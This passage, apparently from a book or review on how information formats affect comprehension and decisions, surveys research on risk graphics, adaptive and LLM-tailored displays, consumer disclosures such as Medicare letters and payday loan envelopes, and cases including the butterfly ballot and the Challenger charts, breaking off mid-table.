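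Of the participants, 66% preferred the bar graph, and most of those said it was easier to read and understand. Yet 59% of bar graph users answered all three questions correctly, compared with 61% of icon users. With about 200 people in each group, the true difference could be as much as about 10 points in either direction. The bar graph didn't show the people who neither had a stroke nor died, but readers could work out that number by subtraction and didn't need it for the questions.

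Scalia and colleagues also divided people by their combined score on tests of numeracy and graph literacy. The table shows the percentage who answered all three questions correctly:

| Numeracy and graph literacy | Icon array | Bar graph |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40% | 45% |
| Higher | 82% | 73% |

This looks like a crossover, but a rough calculation from the published counts gives P = 0.09, so it could be due to chance. People who preferred the bar graph also understood more in general, but that doesn't show that they understood more with a bar graph. Scalia and colleagues don't report whether people did better when they got the format they preferred.

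A preferred format can also leave out information. Carey, Herrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, found that 28% to 30% of cancer patients wanted risk described in words alone. But patients disagreed about what a "very good" chance of remission meant. More than half took it to mean more than 80%, more than 90% or 100%. Numbers were also often misunderstood, with only 17% to 65% of patients understanding them, depending on the format. Patients most often preferred words and numbers together.

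Preferences may not be very stable. *Risk communication in clinical trials* found that people tended to prefer a format other than the one they had first received. There was little sign of this in Scalia and colleagues' experiment, where 32% of those who had used icons preferred icons, compared with 36% of those who had used the bar graph.

The results may conflict because Lusk and Kersnick asked how hard each report would make a task, whereas people asked which display they prefer may also consider its appearance. In Scalia and colleagues' experiment, almost half of those who preferred the icons said they were visually appealing. People may also find it easier to predict which format will work better when the difference is large. Letting people choose between formats that work about equally well does little harm, but it probably won't improve their decisions much. If one format is much better,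 the designer should make it the default even if it's unpopular, as icons were with the physicians in Elting and colleagues' study.

### Displays that respond to the reader

Software can adapt a display to what people do rather than ask them what they want. In *Gaze-Driven Adaptive Interventions for Magazine-Style Narrative Visualizations*, Lallé, Toker and Conati (2019) used an eye tracker to help people read 14 short magazine-style texts, each with a bar chart. When someone had looked long enough at a sentence about particular bars, the software outlined those bars in thick black. The outlines turned grey when the reader moved on to another such sentence.

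The 50 people who had this help answered 74.4% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 71.9% for people who read the same texts without it. This difference could easily be due to chance. But the effect depended on how well people could read charts. With the outlines, accuracy was nearly 11% higher among the weakest third of chart readers, while the strongest readers did about equally well either way.

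The comparison was not randomised, because the people without outlines came from an earlier study. Lallé and colleagues also excluded 13 people from the new group because of eye-tracking problems. Even if the outlines caused the improvement, they didn't harm the stronger readers, so everyone could have them.

In *Who benefits from Visualization Adaptations?*, Satkowski, Kessler and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler kind of help with 42 people by fading the parts of a chart that weren't relevant to the question. People answered faster with faded bar charts and scatter plots, and more accurately with the scatter plots. Weaker chart readers seemed to save more time than stronger ones with the bar charts. Skill didn't change the effect on accuracy, and the fading didn't harm the stronger readers. Everyone saw the ordinary charts first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

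Neither experiment shows that adapting a display to the individual helps. In the fading experiment, researchers prepared each chart by hand to suit the question, so everyone got the same version. The eye tracker did respond to individuals, but the comparison group saw no outlines. To show that the timing mattered, researchers would need another group whose outlines were visible from the start. Permanent outlines would be cheaper and wouldn't need a camera, though they could clutter a chart if the text mentioned many bars.

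Software that chose a chart for each reader would also have to predict who would misread what. *Beyond Literacy* (2026) used people's characteristics and the difficulty of the question to predict whether a given person would interpret a given chart correctly. The best model had an AUC of 0.72. Given a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, it would rate the correct one as more likely to be correct 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model is useful for finding people who may need help, but it doesn't identify the format that would help them, because someone likely to misread a bar chart may be just as likely to misread a table.

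Common personal characteristics may not be much use for choosing a format either. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) found that few of the characteristics they examined were related to how well people actually understood explanations of AI systems. They suggest that researchers keep trying to personalise explanations partly because such characteristics are easy to collect and earlier studies used them.

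### When interaction makes choices worse

Some displays require the reader to do something, and earlier experiments had suggested that this might help. In one, people who drew a bar graph of a drug's side effects judged the risks more accurately than people who only looked at a graph. But *Cool but Counterproductive* (Zikmund-Fisher, Dickson and Witteman, 2011) found the opposite in a randomised experiment with more than 3,000 American adults.

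Participants imagined that they had thyroid cancer and chose between two kinds of radiation treatment. The treatments were equally effective, but in one version of the experiment, one of them was clearly safer:

| Side effect | Beam therapy | Seed therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 12% | 11% |
| Mouth or throat problems | 21% | 15% |

Everyone saw these numbers. Half also saw finished icon arrays, while the others had to fill in blank arrays to match the numbers. Of those who made a choice, 73.8% of the people who saw finished arrays chose the safer treatment, compared with 61.6% of those who had to fill them in.

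This is strong evidence about decision quality, because nothing in the scenario favoured beam therapy. The interactive version also took about three times as long (a median of 155 seconds versus 52), and 23% of people gave up on those pages, compared with 3% of those who saw finished arrays. If everyone who dropped out is counted as not choosing the safer treatment, the gap grows from 12 points to 22.

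Even among people who filled in all four arrays accurately in the interactive task, only 67.5% chose the safer treatment. Numeracy didn't significantly change the effect, so there was no sign that the interactive version suited either more or less numerate people better.

Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suggest that interaction can distract people from the meaning of the numbers. In this task, people could fill in one array at a time without comparing the two treatments, whereas in the Bayesian problems described earlier, the groups of cards were part of the solution. This difference might explain why moving cards helped people with those problems. The researchers also note that they tested only one interface and that real patients would be more motivated.

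### Tailoring text with software

Changing the order of sentences is a simple way to tailor a text without changing its facts. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, tested this with 122 people and four recommendations for leisure activities, such as a film or a concert. Each recommendation came with six sentences about matters such as price, travel and availability.

Participants had previously written their own interpretations of four other situations. Software analysed these texts to estimate which kinds of information each person emphasised and which they mentioned together. It then put the six sentences in a matching order. Each person read one recommendation in an order based on their own profile, one based on someone else's, one based on an average of everyone else's, and one chosen by a language model that had the person's profile and the text. After the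 text disappeared, participants answered two questions about it:

| Basis for the order | Correct answers | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's own profile | 86.5% | 39.3% |
| Another person's profile | 66.0% | 41.0% |
| Average profile | 63.9% | 45.9% |
| Language model using the reader's profile | 73.0% | 45.9% |

The comparison with another person's profile used each profile twice, once for its owner and once for another participant who spoke the same language, so both conditions had the same set of orders and neither had better ones. The 20-point difference must therefore come from the match between order and reader, or from chance, which is very unlikely to produce such a large difference (P < 0.001).

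The gain from tailoring over the best single order is harder to estimate. The order based on the average profile reflects what people emphasise, which may not be what helps them understand. It did no better than another person's order, so a different order shown to everyone might have done much better.

The effect is also surprisingly large for rearranging six short sentences that people could read in under a minute, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. Participants had to answer from memory, so the order may have helped them remember the facts more than understand them. The language model result is weak evidence of what current models could do, because Munduku and Negre used Mistral 7B, a small older model.

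Better understanding didn't detectably change whether people accepted the recommendations. Someone who understands a recommendation better may have a better reason to reject it, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But the experiment had no standard for the right choice, so it can't show that tailoring improved decisions. Munduku and Negre also describe earlier experiments from Tintarev and Masthoff's *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, in which personalised explanations could make people more satisfied but worse at choosing.

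Language models can also rewrite the text itself. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training each read three expert summaries of medical research. For three other pieces of research, they first asked a chatbot at least three questions and then read a summary that a language model had written for them. Their average comprehension score was 9.83 with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse.

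However, the personalised summaries also differed from the expert ones in length and style, and readers may have learned the answers earlier, when they discussed the research with the chatbot. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could also have contributed, although scores didn't rise steadily within either set. A comparison like Munduku and Negre's, in which some people read a summary written for someone else, would show how much of the improvement came from tailoring.

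Readers rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, but their ratings were almost unrelated to their comprehension. The improvement in comprehension also didn't depend on education, health literacy or familiarity with the topic, so they don't predict who would benefit most.

Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. Chan and colleagues had five language models write further summaries, with and without information about the reader, and checked the explanations the models added against medical research. With GPT-5.2, the research supported about 64% of the claims in these explanations when the model had no information about the reader, but only 51% when it had the reader's profile. A personalised summary may therefore be easier to understand but less accurate, a risk that reordering fixed sentences avoids.

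There is even less evidence on charts. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) predicts that language models will make charts easier to adapt to each user, but says researchers still need to find out how adapting them affects comprehension.

### Showing several formats or training the reader

A designer who doesn't know which format suits a reader can show more than one. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger point out that this is less work than matching the format to each reader, because nobody has to test the readers first. They also say that students generally learn more from words and pictures together, and that those with less background knowledge tend to gain most.

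Showing several formats can also help people make decisions, as it did when Larrick and Soll added gallons per 100 miles to miles per gallon. But extra formats give people more to read, and in the online trial on prostate screening, people did worse when they saw icons as well as a table. Tiede and Gaissmaier's experiment with medicines suggests that designers who combine formats should use the same combination for every option.

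Patients and staff in workshops for *Communicating the risk of psychiatric in-patient or enhanced community care in dementia* favoured a combination of numbers, audio and pictures. One healthcare professional pointed out that the law already requires accessible formats. Someone who can't see a chart needs an audio version, and that need justifies providing one without evidence from experiments on thinking styles.

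Training is more practical for people who will make the same kind of decision many times. Doctors interpret test results throughout their careers, so learning to use natural frequencies may be worth an hour of their time. A patient choosing a treatment once is less likely to benefit from a class, and a clearer leaflet would also help later patients.

As people learn, they may need less help from the display. Satkowski and colleagues describe research in which support that helped beginners sometimes made experts do worse. Designers could let readers turn off the extra help, so the display wouldn't need to detect who is an expert.

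## Field experiments on insurance, loans and shopping

Supermarkets, insurers and lenders often publish the facts that customers need, but customers have to find, understand and act on them. Field experiments test whether making one of those steps easier changes what people buy or borrow.

Most of these experiments change more than the format. A letter that compares insurance plans may help because its layout makes the costs easy to compare, but it also saves readers from looking up the costs, reminds them that they have a decision to make, and may tell them something new. If the letter works, it's hard to know how much of the effect comes from the layout.

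### Unit prices in the supermarket

A *unit price* is the price of a standard amount, such as a kilogram. If a 500 g bag of rice costs £1.10 and a 2 kg bag costs £3.80, the unit prices are £2.20 and £1.90 per kilogram, so the larger bag is better value. When each unit price is on its own shelf tag, a shopper comparing a dozen bags has to walk along the shelf and remember the lowest price so far.

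In *The Value of Unit Price Information* (1977), the marketing researcher J. Edward Russo found that shoppers spent 1% less when a supermarket posted unit prices on separate shelf tags, and 3% less when it used both the tags and an organised list of unit prices.

The list gathered prices that were already on the shelves, so it added no information. The extra £2 is therefore almost entirely an effect of format, although a list in the aisle may also have caught the attention of shoppers who ignored the tags. The £2 may slightly overstate the benefit, because the list raised store brands' market share by 5%, and some shoppers may have liked those products less.

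Russo, Staelin and colleagues (1986) found in *Nutrition Information in the Supermarket* that lists of vitamins and minerals improved shoppers' knowledge of nutrition but didn't change what they bought. A list of added sugar did shift sales from high-sugar breakfast cereals to low-sugar ones. The sugar list may have told shoppers something they couldn't easily find on the packets, so its effect is less clearly due to format. Russo and colleagues concluded that displays that save effort work best for things people want to avoid. This fits the theory that people weigh effort against benefit, since a shopper who doesn't care about vitamins gains nothing from comparing them quickly.

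Shops also leave customers to do arithmetic when they advertise discounts. Graffeo, Polonio and Bonini (2015), in *Individual differences in competent consumer choice*, asked 153 people leaving a shopping mall which of two shops had the better deal on the same product. In one pair of offers, a phone was €180 with 15% off at one shop and €220 with 25% off at the other. The final prices, which the shoppers didn't see, were €153 and €165.

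Only 16.3% chose the more expensive deal, and less numerate shoppers did so more often. The error rate was 25% among people who had not worked out both final prices and 9% among those who said they had. Working out both took about 12 seconds longer. Across the three products, the better deal was about €10 cheaper on average, so the extra 12 seconds were associated with an expected saving of about €1.50. That would usually be worth the effort, but the shoppers weren't spending real money. Everyone saw the same format, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes a final price on the label would prevent.

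### Letters about drug plans

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, offers prescription drug cover through competing private plans. The cheapest plan depends on which drugs a person takes. Medicare's website calculates each plan's cost for anyone who enters their drugs, and its telephone staff do the same for callers.

In *Comparison Friction*, Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of sending people the results of this calculation without their having to ask. The 406 people in the main analysis were patients of a Wisconsin hospital with an average age of 75, and they had 54 plans to choose from. One group received a letter showing the predicted annual cost of their current plan, the name and cost of the cheapest plan, how much they would save by switching, and the deadline. They also received a printout comparing all the plans. The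 other group received a letter with the address of the website. Both groups received a booklet explaining how to use the website.

Of those who received the personal figures, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of the others. After adjustment for small differences between the groups, the letter reduced predicted costs by an average of $103 a year per person, including those who didn't switch.

The average recipient could have saved $533 by moving to the cheapest plan, so the letter's average saving of about $103 was roughly a fifth of what was available. Some people saved much more than the average. The adjusted increase in switching was 9.8 percentage points, and if all the savings came from those extra switchers, they saved an average of about $1,050 each ($103 / 0.098). That is almost twice what the average recipient could have saved. People with the most to gain may have been more likely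 to respond, or the letter may also have helped people who would have switched anyway to choose a cheaper plan.

People could have got everything in the letter free from Medicare, but the letter changed much more than the format. It spared them the searching and calculation, recommended a plan and gave a deadline. Kling and colleagues call the gap between having access to comparative information and using it *comparison friction*, and their experiment is good evidence that it can be expensive. The experiment can't show whether a different layout of the same letter would have worked better or worse.

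The recommendation may have mattered a lot. In the 2026 experiment *An evaluation of strategies commonly used by health advocate programs*, people chose between healthcare providers with different costs. Without any help, 31.03% chose the cheapest provider (this matches 9 out of 29, so the group may have been very small). A recommendation was the most effective strategy tested, with a predicted increase of 32.7% in the likelihood of choosing the cheapest provider. Testimonials and an offer to waive the patient's share of the cost had no significant effect. People who understood how patients and insurers share costs were also more likely to choose the cheapest provider, and mistrustful people were less influenced by the recommendation.

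The Wisconsin letter named a plan and gave a dollar figure, but 72% of the people who got it didn't switch plans. A December 2025 review, *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans?*, found the same pattern elsewhere. People whose costs were about to rise by at least $120 a year were more likely to switch than others, but most of them didn't.

Emails had a similar effect in a much larger randomised trial, reported in *Health Plan Switching and Health Care Utilization* (Lovchikova, Feher and Lian, 2024). The 42,470 Californian households in the trial all qualified for a "silver" plan that would cover 94% of their medical costs, but had enrolled in other kinds of plan. Informational emails increased switching to silver plans by 75% in relative terms, which could mean a rise from 4% to 7% or from 40% to 70%. As with the Medicare letters, the emails may have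 worked partly as reminders or by telling people about plans they didn't know they could get.

### Plans that cost more whatever happens

Someone who turns down a cheaper insurance plan may prefer another insurer's service, or want protection in case they need a different drug next year. Kling and colleagues found no sign that their letter moved people into plans with less predictable costs or made them less satisfied, but they had too few participants to rule out either effect.

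Economists also disagree about how many people choose badly. According to *When Less is More* (2026), Abaluck and Gruber found large losses among people choosing Medicare drug plans, and their later exchange with Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers clarified how much such results depend on assumptions about plan features missing from the data. If a researcher leaves out a feature that customers value, a sensible choice will look like an error.

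A stricter test is whether people choose a *dominated* plan, which costs more than another available plan however much care they need. In an invented example, two plans cover the same doctors and treatments. Each has a deductible, the amount a patient pays each year before the insurance starts to pay, and covers all costs after that. Plan A's deductible is $1,000. Plan B's is $500, but its premiums are $600 a year higher.

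| Medical bills in the year | Extra premium plus bills, plan A | Extra premium plus bills, plan B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $600 |
| $400 | $400 | $1,000 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,100 |

Plan B costs $600 more and can save at most $500 on medical bills. Being cautious is no reason to choose it, because it is more expensive even for someone who becomes seriously ill.

In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) found that most of the 23,894 employees they studied at a large American firm chose dominated health plans. The plans differed only in what they cost and how they shared medical bills, so a preference for particular doctors or a particular insurer couldn't explain the choices. The employees' excess spending averaged 24% of their premiums. Low-income employees were more likely to choose a dominated plan, and most employees didn't switch to a better one the following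 year.

All the employees chose from the firm's own menu, so this part of the research did not test format. To find out why they chose as they did, the researchers gave other people similar choices in hypothetical experiments. Many people still chose dominated plans from a short, simple menu, so the menu's size and complexity were not the main problem. People chose dominated plans much less often when the display made each plan's financial consequences clear. Those who understood less about insurance were more likely to choose them.

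The clearer display, like gallons per 100 miles in the experiments on cars, gave people the result of a calculation they could have done themselves if they knew how deductibles work. For those who didn't know, it also supplied knowledge they lacked. Because the choices were hypothetical, these experiments can't show how many of the firm's employees would have switched if they had seen the clearer display.

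### Payday loans in dollars and over time

Payday loans are small loans that fall due on the borrower's next payday. A typical American lender charges $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed. Someone who can't repay on time can renew the loan by paying the fee again. At $45 for every two weeks, a $300 loan costs $270 in fees if the borrower keeps it for three months.

The payday lender posts the fee on the wall and prints the annual interest rate on the loan documents, as the law requires, but borrowers often don't use these figures to work out the total cost of a loan. Bertrand and Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, surveyed 185 borrowers by telephone. About 40% said they didn't know what it would cost to borrow $300 for three months. Most of the others gave roughly the fee for a single pay period.

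For their main experiment, Bertrand and Morse used 77 shops of a national lender in 11 states. Borrowers received their cash in an envelope, and the researchers varied what was printed on it from day to day in each shop. A control group got the lender's usual envelope. Some envelopes in every group also contained a savings planner that listed small expenses borrowers could cut. The lender provided records of what the 1,441 participants borrowed over roughly the next four months. People in the control group borrowed in 54.2% of pay periods.

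| Treatment | What borrowers saw | Change in the chance of borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Cost of a $300 loan over two weeks to three months, from $45 to $270, beside the cost on a credit card, from $2.50 to $15 | −5.9 points |
| Annual rate | 443% for a payday loan, beside 16% for a credit card, 18% for a car loan and 10% for a subprime mortgage | −3.5 points |
| Renewals | How many times people typically renew a loan before repaying it | −3.7 points |
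| Savings planner | Small expenses to cut | −1.1 points |

The dollar envelope reduced borrowing by 11% compared with the control group. This was the only reduction that was statistically significant in all the main analyses.

The experiment doesn't show that people respond to dollars but not to interest rates, because the difference between the two envelopes' effects was well within the range of chance. When the researchers compared borrowing with only the previous year instead of the borrower's whole history, the two reductions were almost identical, at 5.0 and 5.1 points.

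The envelopes weren't quite equivalent either, because the one with the annual rate described a slightly more expensive loan. A $45 fee on a two-week loan of $300 is $15 per $100, or 391% a year (15% × 365/14). The 443% on the other envelope corresponds to a fee of $17 per $100.

Both envelopes also added the cost of other kinds of credit to the cost of the loan, and large coloured print on an envelope full of cash draws attention in a way that loan documents don't. The envelope about renewals gave facts about other borrowers that customers would have had trouble finding. Bertrand and Morse say that they can't isolate a precise mechanism because they combined several psychological principles to make each treatment as powerful as possible. The savings planner was also brightly coloured, and might have seemed even more like a lecture, but it had no detectable effect, so extra attention alone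 probably doesn't explain the result.

The dollar envelope worked least well for borrowers with a college degree. It seemed to work better for people who described themselves as self-controlled, while the envelope with the annual rate seemed to work better for people who didn't. These differences between small groups are weak evidence for giving people different envelopes, because the researchers divided their sample in several ways and even the average difference between the two envelopes is unclear.

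The experiment also had no standard for judging whether a decision was good. Some people who borrowed less may have escaped an expensive habit, but others may have gone without a car repair they needed to get to work. Bertrand and Morse accept that the borrowers who didn't respond may already have been choosing sensibly. The lender's records don't include loans from its competitors. The effect of the dollar envelope was just as large in areas with at most two competing shops, which suggests that people weren't just borrowing elsewhere, although few participants lived in such areas.

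### When disclosure has little effect

A much larger experiment on credit cards gave less reason to rely on disclosure. In *Are Information Disclosures Effective?*, Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017) randomly assigned indebted cardholders in Mexico to receive different messages. Some messages displayed the interest rate prominently, some warned about common mistakes, and others compared recipients with other cardholders. The researchers then followed the recipients' debts, missed payments, account closures and credit scores.

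Displaying the interest rate had no effect, and the warnings and comparisons had modest effects at best. The trial was large enough that it was unlikely to have missed a useful effect, and the researchers found similar results with other banks and other disclosures.

The interest rate message mainly drew attention to a price that cardholders could already find, while the comparisons told them something new about other people. Neither made it easier to pay off a debt. A shopper who sees that one bag of rice is cheaper can buy it, but an indebted cardholder who notices a high interest rate may have no savings and no cheaper lender. Many payday borrowers should have been in the same position, though, so this can't fully explain why the two experiments had different results. Unlike the cardholders, payday borrowers got their message at the counter, with the cash in their hands, and had to decide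 within weeks whether to renew the loan.

### Pension fees in pesos

Pension management fees are usually percentages, which makes them look small. Suppose a worker has 50,000 pesos in a fund that charges 1.2% a year, and another fund charges 0.8%. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is 200 pesos a year, and the amount in pesos grows with the balance.

Hastings and Tejeda-Ashton (2008), in *Financial Literacy, Information, and Demand Elasticity*, ran an experiment with Mexican workers, who choose which company manages their pension savings. The experiment showed the companies' fees either in pesos or as percentages. Workers with little financial knowledge gave more weight to fees when they saw them in pesos. The format made little difference to those with more knowledge, who presumably understood what the percentages meant.

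Of the experiments on financial products, this one comes closest to changing only the format. But to convert a percentage fee into pesos, workers need to know their balance, and their wage if the company also charges a fee on new contributions. A peso figure already incorporates this information and the arithmetic, so the two formats are strictly equivalent only for workers who already know those facts.

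Hastings and Chyn, in *Fees, Framing, and Financial Literacy in the Choice of Pension Manager*, describe a related experiment in Chile. People with less education, income and financial literacy relied more on employers, friends and coworkers when they chose a pension company, and responded more to how the fees were presented.

The easier format mainly helped less skilled people, as in some of the laboratory experiments on numeracy, and there was no sign that it made others choose worse. A regulator could therefore require every company to show fees in pesos. This would not necessarily lead to better pensions, because a more expensive fund can still be the better choice if it reliably earns more. However, people choosing a fund can know its fee for the next year but not its return.

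If a clear format helps people with little financial knowledge most because they respond more to presentation, a misleading format is likely to harm them most too. Companies have a reason to choose the format that makes their fees look smallest.

### Real stakes and mixed treatments

In a laboratory experiment, people may choose badly because a good choice earns them only a few cents more. The people in Wisconsin could have saved an average of more than $500 a year, and the employees studied by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor also lost real money, yet most of them didn't choose the cheapest option. So higher stakes don't reliably make people do a calculation that the format leaves to them, perhaps because they don't know how much is at stake until they have done it.

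Field experiments can also show whether an effect lasts. The dollar envelope reduced the chance of borrowing by 3.5 percentage points in the first pay period and 6.4 in the second, perhaps because people needed time to save enough to repay the loan. In the Medicare experiment, the letter still appeared to reduce costs by $93 in the second year, but the margin of error was more than $300, so the effect could have disappeared.

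Neither experiment could show how companies would respond if everyone received the same information. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) argued that this seriously limits the payday result, because the lender's behaviour stayed the same throughout. A lender that lost customers because of a printed fee table might change its fees or add a new charge that the table didn't cover. Competition could also make the effect larger than in the experiment, if easier price comparison forced companies to lower their prices.

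The drawback of this realism is that readers in different groups seldom see the same facts. An experiment could keep the facts the same and still study real choices by sending everyone a letter with the same plans, predicted costs, recommendation and deadline. Half the letters would list the plans alphabetically and the other half by total cost. The difference between the two groups would probably be much smaller than the 11-point difference between a full comparison and a web address. To detect a difference of 3 points reliably, researchers would need about 3,500 people in each group, many more than Kling and colleagues had but far fewer than the Californian email trial had.

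## Cases from elections, spaceflight and government briefings

Some of the best-known claims about presentation format come from single events that nobody can repeat with a different display. A confusing ballot may have decided the 2000 US presidential election, and some writers blame poor charts for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. To judge such claims, we need to know whether people had complete information and what evidence could show whether the format caused their mistake.

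### The butterfly ballot

In November 2000, voters in Palm Beach County, Florida, chose a president by punching a hole in a card. The candidates' names were on two facing pages, like the wings of a butterfly, with a single column of holes between them. The holes belonged alternately to the left and right pages, so the top of the ballot looked roughly like this:

```
Left page              Hole      Right page
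George W. Bush  ----    3
                        4  ----  Pat Buchanan
Al Gore         ----    5
```

Someone who read only the left page saw Bush, the Republican, first and Gore, the Democrat, second. A Gore supporter might therefore punch the second hole, which was a vote for Buchanan, the Reform Party candidate. A Bush supporter who misread the ballot in the same way would still punch the correct hole.

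Theresa LePore, the county's supervisor of elections, reportedly spread the names over two pages to make the type larger. If so, a change meant to help voters read the names made it harder for them to match each name to its hole.

The ballot showed every name and every hole, so the information was complete, and a single-column ballot would have given voters the same facts. It is also unusually clear what counts as a bad decision, because voting for a candidate by accident is a mistake whatever the voter's politics. But these voters had already decided whom they wanted, and the ballot only interfered with recording the choice, so the case provides little evidence about which formats help people compare their options.

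Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Buchanan received 3,411 votes in Palm Beach County, and thousands of voters there complained about the ballot. Complaints after a narrow defeat are weak evidence, so Wand, Shotts and colleagues (2001), in *The Butterfly Did It*, looked for signs of the mistake in the votes themselves. (They had also been unpaid expert witnesses in one of the lawsuits over the ballot.)

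They first predicted Buchanan's vote in each county from the 1996 election results and the makeup of the population. They predicted 438 votes in Palm Beach, 2,973 fewer than he received. After allowing for chance variation, his vote exceeded the prediction by more in Palm Beach than in any other of the 3,053 American counties they analysed, though Palm Beach came second in some other versions of the model. In 1996, when the county did not use a butterfly ballot, the Reform candidate Ross Perot did slightly worse there than predicted.

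This shows that something unusual happened, but not that the ballot caused it. The county used the butterfly layout only at polling stations, and absentee voters chose among the same candidates on a ballot with a different layout. Only 0.22% of absentee voters chose Buchanan, compared with 0.85% of election-day voters. At the absentee rate, Buchanan would have received 854 election-day votes instead of 3,310, which suggests that about 2,456 votes for him were mistakes.

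Absentee voters may have different politics from people who vote in person. Wand and colleagues therefore made the same comparison in Florida's other 66 counties. Buchanan's share did not differ significantly between the two groups in any of them.

They also had records of individual ballots, which showed how the same person had voted for president and for the US Senate. The percentages who voted for Buchanan were:

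| Senate vote | Election-day ballots | Absentee ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Nelson (Democrat) | 1.02% | 0.17% |
| Joel Deckard (Reform) | 5.90% | 8.08% |

Deckard's supporters were no more likely to choose Buchanan on the butterfly ballot than on the absentee ballot, but Nelson's were six times as likely. That increase of about 0.85 percentage points amounts to about 2,300 mistaken votes among Nelson's 269,835 election-day voters. Because 89.6% of Nelson's absentee supporters chose Gore, Wand and colleagues concluded that at least 2,000 of the mistaken votes should have gone to Gore.

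That would have been enough to change the result. Suppose 2,055 of the 2,456 mistaken votes were meant for Gore and, implausibly, the other 401 were all meant for Bush. Correcting them would still have given Gore a net gain of 1,654 votes, about three times Bush's winning margin.

Buchanan won 0.78% of the vote in Palm Beach County, but only 0.3% in Florida as a whole. Some early commentators still doubted that there was anything to explain. In the Independent Institute's *Are There 3,000 Nazis in Palm Beach County?*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok argued that Buchanan got many votes there because the county was large, and that Buchanan's share was consistent with the rest of Florida.

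*The Buchanan Vote in Florida* (2000) raised a better objection, that the Reform Party may simply have been popular in the county. John McGuire, a Reform candidate for the House of Representatives, got 2,651 votes there without a butterfly layout. Wand and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing precincts (small voting districts) within McGuire's constituency. McGuire did worse in the more Democratic precincts, as one would expect of a candidate well to the right of the Democrats, while Buchanan did better in them.

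Of the three cases, this one has the strongest causal evidence because the layout would produce such a specific pattern. Any other explanation has to account for extra support that appeared only on election day, only in the presidential race, and mainly among people who otherwise voted Democratic. Wand and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sinclair and others (2000), which found that a two-column ballot could confuse people more and cause more errors than a single-column one.

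The estimate of 2,000 may also be too low as a measure of the ballot's total harm. It covers only valid votes, so it leaves out anyone who spoiled the ballot by punching two holes.

### The Challenger charts

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber-like seals called O-rings. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, suspected that cold made the rings less flexible and slower to seal.

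The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended not flying below 53°F. The forecast for launch time was 26°F to 29°F. Thiokol's managers passed the recommendation to NASA, which asked them to reconsider. The managers then approved the launch despite their engineers' objections.

Edward Tufte, a specialist in data visualization, argued in *Visual Explanations* that poor charts were a direct cause of the Challenger disaster. The engineers had prepared 13 charts, but hardly any related temperature to O-ring damage. The engineers also highlighted two earlier launches in which gas had leaked past a ring, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. Anyone who compared only those two might conclude that temperature made no difference.

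Tufte thought the engineers should have drawn one plot with a point for every earlier launch, temperature along the bottom and the amount of O-ring damage up the side. It would have shown damage increasing as the temperature fell from about 65°F to 53°F, and the forecast temperature far below that of any earlier launch. Tufte wrote that if they had shown such a plot or a proper table, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

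Tufte's plot would include the launches without damage. In an invented example, there is one launch at 53°F and ten at about 75°F, with one leak at each temperature. The two leaks alone suggest no pattern, but the leak rate is 100% in cold weather and 10% in warm weather. A chart without the nine safe launches omits facts that the reader needs, so Tufte's plot and the engineers' charts were not informationally equivalent.

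Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, replied that the engineers could not have drawn the plot because they did not know the temperatures for all the earlier launches, although they had tried to get them. The engineers had also asked for data to help explain why so much gas had leaked in a launch the previous January, but had not received it.

The reply also objects to both axes of the plot. The vertical axis gives too much weight to erosion of the rings, whereas the engineers were mainly worried about *blow-by*, hot gas getting past the rings. The horizontal axis mixes ring temperature with air temperature. In the January 1985 launch, the air was at 64°F, but the engineers calculated that the rings had warmed to only 53°F after an exceptionally cold spell. Plotting that launch by air temperature moves it 11 degrees to the right, and the plot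 loses the badly damaged cold launch that makes the trend so striking.

Boisjoly had a personal interest in defending the engineers, but he also knew first-hand what information they had. NASA and Thiokol together could presumably have compiled a list of air temperatures. If so, the two organisations jointly had complete information, but the people who had to make the argument that evening did not, and a better layout could not have supplied what they lacked.

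The engineers had already concluded that the launch was too dangerous, so a better chart could have helped only by persuading the managers and NASA. They had other warnings that were easy to understand. They knew that the engineers opposed the launch, and the boosters were certified only down to 40°F. Robison and colleagues add that Thiokol apparently had to prove that the shuttle was not ready to fly, when an increased risk should have been enough to make people pause. Officials who wanted proof of failure might have objected that Tufte's plot had no launches near 29°F.

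The case still supports a modest claim about format. When temperature and damage are on different charts, readers have to find and combine the figures themselves, which is the extra search that Larkin and Simon described. With the right data, a single plot would probably have made the engineers' argument easier to follow. But nobody knows whether it would have stopped the launch, and the case doesn't show that people with complete information chose badly because of a format.

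### Briefings for US presidents

The President's Daily Brief is a classified summary of world events that US intelligence agencies prepare for the president, and they have often changed its form for a new president. In the summer of 1961, the CIA reformatted its daily material to suit John F. Kennedy. The historian David Priess told Stratfor that Kennedy, unlike Dwight Eisenhower, liked to move quickly between topics. The new version had only a few items a day, written in a journalistic style and without the usual classification markings.

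Helgerson, in *Getting to Know the President*, a history published by the CIA, describes more recent changes. George W. Bush liked to read a little, get the point and then question the briefer. The next administrations differed in length, medium and delivery:

| Reader | Written brief | Use |
|---|---|---|
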